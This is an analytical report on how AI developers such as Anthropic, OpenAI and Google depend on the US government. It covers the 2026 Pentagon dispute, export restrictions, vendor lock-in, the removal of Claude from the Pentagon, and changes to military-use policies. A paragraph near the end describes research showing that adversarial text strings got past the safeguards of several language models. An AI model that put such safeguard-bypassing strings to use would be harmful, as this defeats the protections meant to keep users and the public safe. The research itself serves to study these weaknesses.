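Officials can hurt a developer far more by restricting its sales than by canceling its contract. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, the company disabled both for every customer. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* said switching the models off was the only way to comply in time. The department later lifted the restrictions.

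Anthropic was selling about $890 million worth of services a week that quarter. If it lost 11 percent of its sales during a week without the two models, it lost as much as the Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. The loss may have been smaller, because some customers could switch to older versions of Claude. No public evidence shows that officials imposed the restrictions because of the February dispute.

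Chip export licenses are another form of permission, and they matter most to developers that build abroad. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a very large data center project in Abu Dhabi, and the American chips for it can't leave the United States without the Commerce Department's approval. A developer that keeps its computing in the United States doesn't need these licenses, but it still depends on tariffs and trade policy because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

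State and local officials grant most of the permits for American data centers, but federal agencies control federal land, some environmental approvals and some of the rules for connecting to the grid. Delays are expensive because developers promise to pay for computing power long before they use it. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that much of this cost is fixed, while Anthropic's revenue rises and falls with customers' usage. But the data centers' landlords usually apply for the permits, so an official who delayed permits to slow Anthropic down would also slow down Amazon or Google.

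Investigations are easier for officials to start. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating several AI companies, including Anthropic. Because it is looking at several companies, this is weak evidence of retaliation against any one of them. But a company under investigation has to hand over documents and use executives' time, and it may hesitate to oppose the administration again. Anthropic's listing also brings it under closer supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what public companies tell investors.

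Officials can also put indirect pressure on a developer through its investors. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, and both sell to the Pentagon. Cloud providers brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, ITPro reports, or about $16 billion. Hegseth's ban threatened those sales too, which helps explain Anthropic's alarm in March. But Amazon and Google also have a strong reason to defend Anthropic in Washington because their stakes are so large. Foreign investors are more exposed because a federal committee can block or unwind their investments in sensitive American companies. Funds from Gulf states have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

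Personal ties are the hardest to weigh. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, joined an advisory council on national security that Anthropic set up in 2025. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. A reserve officer has to obey military orders while on duty, but those orders don't bind his company. People with this background probably influence a company more through what they consider normal. A board member who spent decades in intelligence may think an agency's request is reasonable when a colleague would see a problem with it. They also know whom to call when the company wants something from the government, so the influence goes both ways.

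### The cost of refusing a demand

A developer that is thinking of refusing a demand can estimate the cost by adding three amounts:

- the direct contract it would lose;
- its other business that depends on Pentagon work, multiplied by the chance that officials exclude it;
- the value of other state favors at risk, multiplied by how much refusing raises the chance of losing them.

The last amount should include only the risk added by refusing the state, because a developer that agrees to everything can still face export restrictions on a model that officials consider dangerous.

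The table shows the calculation Anthropic might have done in February 2026, measured against annual sales of about $19 billion, based on the first quarter's pace. The narrow case assumes that only Pentagon-related work suffers. The broad case uses Rao's estimate for the whole business, which already allowed for some customers ignoring Hegseth's ban.

**Estimated cost of Anthropic's refusal over one year**

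| Item | Narrow case | Broad case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | $100 million | $100 million | Contract ceiling; assumes the Pentagon would have spent all of it |
| Other business lost if excluded | $300 million | $2.9 billion | Narrow: assumes $400 million of contractor business and a 75 percent loss, the middle of Anthropic's range. Broad: assumes "multiple billions" means $3 billion, less the direct contract |
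| Chance of exclusion | 50 percent | 50 percent | Assumption |
| Expected loss of that business | $150 million | $1.45 billion | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Other state favors | $36 million | $36 million | Assumes refusing adds a 10 percent chance of a two-week ban on the best models that costs half of sales |
| **Total** | **About $290 million** | **About $1.6 billion** | |
| **Share of annual sales** | **1.5 percent** | **8 percent** | |

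The broad case would have been painful but survivable for a company growing this fast. Officials did exclude Anthropic, and setting the chance of exclusion to 100 percent brings the totals to about $440 million and $3 billion. The exclusion that survived in court is much closer to the narrow case.

The figure for other state favors is the least certain and matters most. If refusing added a 25 percent chance of a three-month ban that halved sales, the expected loss would be about $590 million, more than twice the rest of the narrow case. At the third quarter's level of sales, the expected loss would be about $2.1 billion. Anthropic has grown enough that the Pentagon contract is trivial to it, but losing permission to sell would now cost it more.

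The estimate leaves out what a developer might gain by refusing. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart the weekend after the break with the Pentagon, and some of the users it gained presumably stayed. The estimate also leaves out what a developer might lose by agreeing, such as customers and employees who object to military work.

The estimate would be very different for other developers. A startup with $400 million in annual sales and a $100 million Pentagon contract would have a quarter of its income at risk from that contract alone. xAI's owner, SpaceX, launches military satellites and has told investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business. If xAI refused a demand over Grok, SpaceX would also have to consider its launch business. For a developer in that position, the direct contract for the model is a very poor measure of the pressure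 it faces.

### Can so little revenue buy much influence?

There is a good case that the Pentagon can't sway Anthropic by threatening 0.2 percent of its sales. No sensible executive would change a product used by millions of customers to protect so little revenue, and Anthropic's conduct fits this view. It refused to change its product, lost the contract and still went public nine months later. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, together roughly three times the computing bills due within a year. Its seven founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so ordinary shareholders can't force it to settle with the Pentagon. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not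 to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

One problem with this argument is that, before the talks collapsed, Anthropic had already given up most of its usage restrictions for a customer that provided at most about 1 percent of its sales. Revenue that small does little to explain the concessions. The company may simply have thought that most military uses were legitimate. It may also have expected defense work to grow, or wanted goodwill from a government with power over the rest of its business. If goodwill was the reason, the contract's small size is a poor measure of the influence that came with it.

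The argument is right about the contract itself, which is the weakest of these ties for a developer of Anthropic's size. Contractor business matters more, though losing most of it seems to have cost Anthropic around 1 percent of sales. The strongest tie is the government's power to decide whether, and to whom, a developer may sell its best models, because it can affect nearly all of the company's revenue within days. This power is awkward to use because doing so takes a tool away from American businesses, invites a lawsuit and requires a security reason that officials can defend in public. Still, a developer can't be sure that officials will hold back, and the risk is greatest just before it releases a new model.

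## Estimating how much the government depends on a few developers

Losing the Pentagon's contract cost Anthropic little, but a developer can press officials only if they would struggle without its model. In February an official conceded, while criticizing Anthropic, that the military would find Claude hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" on specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. The months in between are the best public evidence of how much a military comes to depend on one developer.

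The Pentagon's use of Claude resembled a hospital's reliance on the software that holds its patient files. The hospital could buy a rival's software, but it faces vendor lock-in until it moves the files and retrains the nurses. The government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, looks more like a hospital's reliance on the only drug that treats a certain disease. Changing drugs would take little retraining, but the hospital depends on this one until another company makes a good substitute.

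### Where lock-in builds up

An agency that uses a frontier model also relies on a data center, often another company's software built on the model, and staff who have learned how to get good answers from it. Any of these can make it hard for the agency to switch suppliers.

| Layer | What ties the agency down | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, automated tasks and tests written around one model's behavior | Rewriting the prompts and testing the new model on the same work |
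| Cloud | Models that run only in certain approved data centers | Moving the data, or waiting until the agency's own cloud can host the new model |
| Integrator's product | Data feeds, screens and workflows inside a product such as Palantir's Maven | Rebuilding them in another company's product |
| Staff habits | Skill with one tool, and trust in it | Retraining, and a period of slower work |

Lock-in to a model is easy to underestimate because every large language model accepts ordinary English. Suppose a naval analyst has a prompt that turns a hundred ship reports into a table of the ships' positions. Another model given the same prompt adds a sentence of caution above the table or writes the positions in a different format, and the mapping program that reads the table stops working. If each fix takes an hour, an office with 300 such prompts needs about two months of one person's work,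 not counting time to check the results.

Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks partly because of the cloud it ran on. A defense official told Defense One (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, 2026) that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud program. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. Michael gave Fortune (2026) a different reason, saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while its rivals were slower to send engineers to work alongside customers. Both reasons would have applied even if Claude had been no better than the other models.

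Palantir negotiated its deal to use Anthropic's tools in Maven in the second half of 2024, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. By March 2026, Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (Air Force Times, 2026). That same month, the Pentagon reportedly decided to make Maven a "program of record," which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt (Semafor, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*, 2026). An integrator like Palantir makes it easier to change models but is hard to replace. The Pentagon reduced its reliance on Anthropic partly by relying more on Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

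### What a replacement has to pass

A new supplier is at a disadvantage even if its model is better, because it can't use the security approvals granted to an existing supplier. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in June 2025 the government also approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the government-wide security review for cloud services.

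Officials also have to recertify the systems that contained the old model. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months. Defense One's sources expected the military to go without a comparable tool on its classified networks for at least three months, and perhaps a year or more. By Saunders' estimate, the Pentagon would finish in the spring of 2027 at the earliest, but the Pentagon said it had finished in about seven months.

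One likely reason for the gap is that the government sets most of these requirements itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its deal for classified settings within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A department that approves its own suppliers can move one up the queue or run two reviews at once. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did either, or whether it also shortened testing. If it did shorten testing, it saved time but increased the risk that the new models will fail in use.

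Low introductory prices can also create lock-in. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. OpenAI charged the same, and Google and xAI charged less. Staff get used to a tool before the agency has budgeted for its full price, and the agency learns how much it needs the tool when the discount ends. But all four companies offered discounts within weeks of each other, so an agency could try several tools for a few dollars, which makes lock-in less likely.

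### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out on February 27, which would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. On April 2 she signed a second memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two memos and found them almost identical, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin had suspended one of the government's two designations of the company a week before the second memo, which may explain the change.

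Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21, 49 days into the new 180-day period. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Many software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it rents sends requests to Claude. Microsoft kept Claude in its office software and its GitHub programming service for customers other than the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. A contractor that used those services for all its work had to determine which of its projects could still use Claude.

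CBS News reported that only Davies could grant exemptions and that her order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) lists her conditions. The work had to directly support national security operations, "no viable alternative" could exist, and the unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The Pentagon has not published a list of exemptions, so outsiders can't tell how many Davies granted, if any.

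Some users delayed the switch away from Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters in March that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle. Others complied and lost time. One official said people had gone back to Excel for some searches of large data sets, and developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.

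ChatGPT and Grok took over Claude's work on Maven. In September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that the work had moved "months ago." He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. But an IT contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* also reports that the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven around the end of September.

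These accounts are hard to reconcile. Palantir may have changed the main model while some older workflows kept calling Claude. Michael also had an incentive to describe the move as a success, and he was comparing the ChatGPT of September with the version of Claude that users remembered. On the unclassified side, a defense official had expected more frontier models on GenAI.mil before the summer, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived at the end of August.

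The Pentagon hasn't said what removing Claude cost. Suppose 20,000 people used Claude regularly, each lost two hours a week for 12 weeks, and an hour of their time costs $100. The lost time would come to $48 million, about half of what Anthropic's contract could have paid in a year. Rebuilding software and recertifying systems would add to that, but even a total of $480 million would be about 0.05 percent of a defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. An intelligence error in the Iran war caused by a poorly tested replacement would be much more serious, and outsiders can't know whether one happened.

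The removal supports the Pentagon's view that it can do without any single developer, since it managed the change in about seven months while fighting a war. However, conditions were unusually good because Anthropic offered to help with the handover, three rivals already had Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic could not switch Claude off during the change. A developer that runs the model in its own data center could stop service the same day, leaving the military without a frontier model until a replacement was ready.

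### The continued demand for Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Anthropic's newest model. On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections that would let them use Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. The Treasury wanted to use the model to look for flaws in its own software. On April 19, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using an early version, Mythos Preview.

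Access was erratic from then on. In June, agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or what to do with it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency, received full access to Mythos Preview at about that time. Then parts of the NSA lost access to the later Mythos 5 after the White House limited its use, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) reports that by early July the administration had cleared more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5.

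Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) interprets the exceptions in Trump's June memorandum as allowing the NSA to keep Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told the outlet that the memorandum responds to the government's "dependency on single suppliers." By allowing exceptions, the government effectively admits that it can't always end that dependency on its own schedule.

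Several companies' models can sort documents, write summaries and draft code well enough, so the Pentagon had alternatives when it dropped Claude. In testing, Mythos found software flaws that would normally take the world's best hackers to uncover. An agency that defends networks can't comfortably use the second-best model for finding flaws, because an attacker with the best one may find them first. The government depends on Mythos because it is ahead of other models, so that dependence would shrink if a rival caught up. The NSA had been using Mythos for only a few months, so if it switched models it would have fewer workflows to rewrite than the Maven teams had.

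Anthropic may have created some of the early demand itself by announcing how dangerous its model was. One administration official accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win access to agencies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which relays reporting by Axios. But the announcement doesn't explain why agencies still wanted the model after testing it. Judge Lin noted in late August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings.

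The lead helped Anthropic less than the company might have expected. Trump met Amodei twice in a week around the end of September and praised him in public, but the Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic in force. A developer with the best model can get a hearing at the White House and still may not be able to change one department's decision.

### Ways to depend less

Michael's remedy is to buy from all the companies. "I need redundancy," he told Fortune, and said he wanted to give them all exactly the same terms. This approach has already worked once, when ChatGPT and Grok took over from Claude. But it is expensive, because officials have to test and secure every model they keep ready. Staff also won't have the prompts and training to use a backup in an emergency if nobody works with it beforehand. If the Pentagon wants ChatGPT as a real substitute for Grok, some units have to work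 with each of them every week.

Portability rules are meant to make it easier to switch developers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, with terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and keeping prices clear. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, where the Pentagon had its trouble with Claude. Such terms can get an agency's documents, prompts and logs back in a usable format, but they can't make a new model behave like the old one. The most useful thing for an agency to own may be a set of tests. If the naval analyst's office keeps 200 old ship reports with the correct tables, it can run any new model on them in an afternoon and see what the model gets wrong.

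Holding the weights of an open-weight model gives an agency the strongest protection against a supplier that changes its mind, because the developer can't withdraw the model and has no practical say over how the agency uses it. Reflection, which is already on the Pentagon's classified list, builds such models. But the agency needs its own engineers to run and update the model, which is usually weaker than the best commercial product. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which the Pentagon doesn't want to rely on. Open-weight models are therefore a good fallback for routine office work, but they can't easily replace Mythos.

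The government could also train its own models, which is realistic for narrow jobs. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video. Training a general frontier model would be much harder, because the government would have to match computing commitments on the scale of Anthropic's $895 billion and compete for a small number of researchers. The Air Force Research Laboratory tried a smaller project in 2024, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work called NIPRGPT, and closed it once commercial products were available.

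### Suppliers that can fail together

Several suppliers protect a customer only if they don't all fail at once. Suppose each of two developers has a 2 percent chance of being unavailable in a given month. If the causes are unrelated, both are unavailable together in about one month in 2,500. Now suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a cloud provider they share. Both are then unavailable in about one month in 100, or 25 times as often, though each is as reliable as before.

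The leading developers share cloud providers. By February 2026, OpenAI had added a partnership with Amazon, Anthropic's main host, to its older one with Microsoft. The choice of provider is even narrower on classified networks, because few companies run data centers approved for secret work.

The developers also share investors. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and a month later Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Google holds a large stake in Anthropic, and in 2015 it bought part of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If investors stopped funding AI, several of the Pentagon's suppliers would have to cut back in the same year, leaving officials with fewer alternatives. These stakes don't give an investor control over what a model refuses.

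Flaws shared by different companies' models are harder to see. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found strings of text that got past the safeguards of openly available models, and many of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. An analyst who checks ChatGPT's reading of a report against Grok's may therefore take their agreement as confirmation when both have made the same mistake.

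### Britain's dependence on American developers

The US government has legal power over the companies it depends on, but an allied government that uses the same models has much less, and it can lose access over a dispute it has no part in. Britain has no British-owned frontier developer, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The British defense ministry has given Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without an open competition. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. According to the BBC, some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so if they stopped using it, they could also lose a channel to their most important partner.

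When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the American export order, British customers lost access too. According to Park, the administration later cleared Mythos 5 for American organizations, including their foreign employees. A British engineer at an American bank in London could therefore have regained the model before a British ministry did. The British government could ask for a copy on servers that British staff control, as the Pentagon had with Claude Gov. That copy would keep running if the developer cut off its other customers, although American export law might still restrict its use and the updates would probably stop.

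Britain can offer model testing in return. Its AI Security Institute evaluates leading models before release, and American developers use the results. The testing gives British officials early knowledge of what the models can do and some goodwill with the companies, but it wouldn't restore a service that Washington had ordered a company to stop.

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, doesn't help member states either, because it excludes defense entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Each government has to negotiate its own terms with a military supplier. France has gone further than Britain in finding a domestic supplier. Its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. French forces accept a weaker model in order to use a developer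 based outside the United States, but Mistral still trains on NVIDIA chips, which American export rules cover.

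## Judging whether defense ties change what developers refuse

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all loosened their rules on military use and came to supply American defense agencies, directly or through partners. Defense work may have weakened the rules. The companies might also have changed their minds about the military first and looked for contracts afterwards, or something else, such as fear of China, might have caused both.

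### How to test the claim

Suppose a paint maker forbids customers to use its paint on weapons, wins a navy contract, and drops the ban a month later. The timing suggests that the contract caused the change, but if a rival with no navy customers drops a similar ban the same month, something that affected both firms is a better explanation.

The same reasoning works for AI developers. An analyst can compare a company's rules before and after its nearest defense deal. They can also compare companies that have deals with companies that don't, and look for other causes, mainly competition, changed beliefs about China and political pressure.

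All of these checks are weaker than they sound. A company can relax its rules to qualify for a contract it hopes to win, before anything is signed. There is almost no comparison group, because every leading American developer has gone into defense in some form. Written rules are also only an indirect measure of what a model refuses. A better test would give the commercial and government versions of a model the same few hundred requests every year and count the refusals, but no such results are public for government versions.

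### Google's exit from Project Maven

The first big change went in the opposite direction from the claim. Google signed a contract in September 2017 to help Project Maven analyze drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and at least a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

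Days later Google published its *AI Principles*. A 2024 copy still ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people," along with surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms."

Google's pledge was narrower than it sounded. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company would keep working with the military on noncombat tasks, but didn't say how anyone would hold it to the principles. The pledge might have allowed much of what the Pentagon now does with Gemini, because injury isn't the principal purpose of a general model that summarizes intelligence reports.

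In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. In December 2022 it won a share of the program that replaced JEDI, but it kept the limits in those principles for another two years, so winning a large defense contract didn't immediately lead it to drop them.

### The changes of 2024 and 2025

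Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the company then deleted "military and warfare" without announcing it. OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. A spokesman first said OpenAI wanted clearer rules, then later said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

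OpenAI's Pentagon contract came about a year and a half after the wording changed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that defense ties didn't cause the change. The spokesman's answer is better evidence than the dates, and it shows that a defense project the company wanted was part of the reason. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the new wording put compliance with the law ahead of safety. Two years later, the Pentagon demanded that every supplier accept much the same principle.

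Meta's license for Llama, its family of free models, prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the partners and wrote that Scale AI was adapting the model to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

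Contract revenue explains little here, since Meta gives Llama away. The company was more likely responding to the prospect of regulation. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Daily Maverick, 2024). In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days. But he thought it was partly responding to the kind of reaction the story provoked in Congress, where one committee chairman called for export controls on American AI. A company that wants to keep publishing its weights has good reason to show Washington that open models help the American military.

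Anthropic loosened its limits on how Claude could be used while it was taking on defense work. In June 2024, the month it says Claude reached classified networks, the company announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its general bans on weapons work and malicious cyber operations. That November it offered Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, as the newsletter article *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes. By January 2026 it had given up most of its remaining limits, though not the red lines, while negotiating with an existing customer.

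Google removed its list of forbidden applications on February 4, 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, and said democracies should lead and companies should help support national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also startled the industry in January with a cheap and capable model, and Google's Pentagon contract for frontier AI followed in July. Because the change of president, DeepSeek's model and the contract all came within six months, the dates can't show which mattered most.

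**Changes in developers' military-use rules, dated against defense deals**

| Change | Date | Nearest defense deal | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven and adopts limits | June 2018 | Nine months after it signed the Maven contract | Staff protest, bad publicity |
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military use | January 2024 | DARPA work already planned; Pentagon contract about 18 months later | Policy rewrite for ordinary users, competition |
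| Anthropic creates exceptions for agencies | June 2024 | Same month Claude reached classified networks | Belief that many military uses are legitimate |
| Meta opens Llama to defense users | November 2024 | Announced together with the partnerships | Threat of export controls, rivalry with China |
| Google drops its weapons pledge | February 2025 | Five months before its Pentagon AI contract | New administration, rivalry with China |
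| Anthropic drops most remaining limits for the Pentagon | Fall 2025 to January 2026 | A few months after its Pentagon contract, during talks on GenAI.mil | Wish for goodwill, growing trust in the model |
| OpenAI, xAI and Google accept "all lawful uses" | By the end of April 2026 | Part of the deals themselves | Anthropic's exclusion as a warning |

### What the dates support

Four companies loosened their rules within about 13 months, although their defense business at the time ranged from a large cloud contract at Google to almost nothing at OpenAI. This looks more like the result of a shared cause than of four separate contracts. Competition is a good candidate, because each company that dropped its ban made it harder for the others to justify keeping theirs. Beliefs about China probably mattered too, although a company that wants government business has reason to talk about China whether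 or not it is worried. Pressure from the Trump administration can't explain the changes at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, because all three came before the 2024 election, Meta's by one day.

The 2026 agreements are a much clearer case of defense ties changing what developers could refuse, because those that wanted the work had to accept Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause.

Even so, a developer's history with the Pentagon did not reliably predict whether it would agree. Anthropic refused, although it had worked on classified networks for longer than any other frontier developer. Google, which was new to classified work with Gemini, accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. This is weak evidence about developers in general, because with so few companies one stubborn chief executive can change the pattern. But it counts against the idea that defense work steadily makes a company less willing to refuse.

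### Did employee protest move any company?

Google's exit from Maven is the only case in which employees got a company to give up a military contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) quotes their demand that Google "should not be in the business of war." The evidence that the protest worked is unusually direct. Sources quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) said Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

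Workers protested again in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed it by the evening of February 26, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters from workers at Amazon and Microsoft.

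On March 13, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. Employees rarely back a competitor against a customer their own employer is courting. The court upheld the designation anyway, and Google still signed its classified agreement in April.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, objecting to domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic," and the company improved the wording but went ahead with the deal. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time and press coverage was very negative, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed to the changes.

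Google's staff got less when they objected to its classified agreement. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 signed a letter against the agreement when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Google told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The thousand signers were about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, whereas the 4,000 who signed in 2018 were almost 5 percent of a workforce of about 85,000.

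A former employee who quit over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said that after 2018 Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know the new agreement existed. Executives could also now argue against refusing by pointing to what happened to Anthropic.

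Maven was a single project, so staff could ask Google to end it without affecting the company's other work. Gemini is a general model, and the people who improve it for schools and offices are also improving it for the Pentagon. A researcher who wants no part in the military work may have to leave the company. A threat to quit still puts pressure on the company if it comes from a few dozen people with scarce skills, but quitting is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

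### The replacement argument

Many people inside these companies defend military work by saying that refusing it only hands the job to a less careful rival. The argument is strongest when the military can easily find another supplier. Suppose the military's use of a careful developer's model would do 10 units of harm, its use of a careless rival's model would do 20, and using neither would do none. If the developer refuses and the chance that a rival steps in is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p*, so refusing reduces expected harm only if *p* is below one half. This example leaves out the benefits of military use, which a rival would also supply.

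The replacement argument was right about supply in February 2026. OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so *p* was close to 1.

Its critics reply that, besides removing one supplier, a refusal can change the terms the next supplier gets, reveal to the public what the customer asked for, and make the demand harder for the customer to press. In the example above, a refusal that cut the harm done by the rival from 20 to below 10 would be worth making even if the rival was certain to step in.

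OpenAI's deal is the best available test of this reply. If Anthropic had given way, the Pentagon would have had Claude for "all lawful uses." Altman said on February 27 that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud, control its safeguards and have researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. Axios expected officials to resist these ideas as they had resisted Anthropic's. But by OpenAI's account it got all of them, and days later it added the clause against deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. On surveillance, then, the Pentagon's written terms with OpenAI were stricter than "all lawful uses." On weapons they were about the same, since OpenAI's limit applies only where law or policy already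 requires human control.

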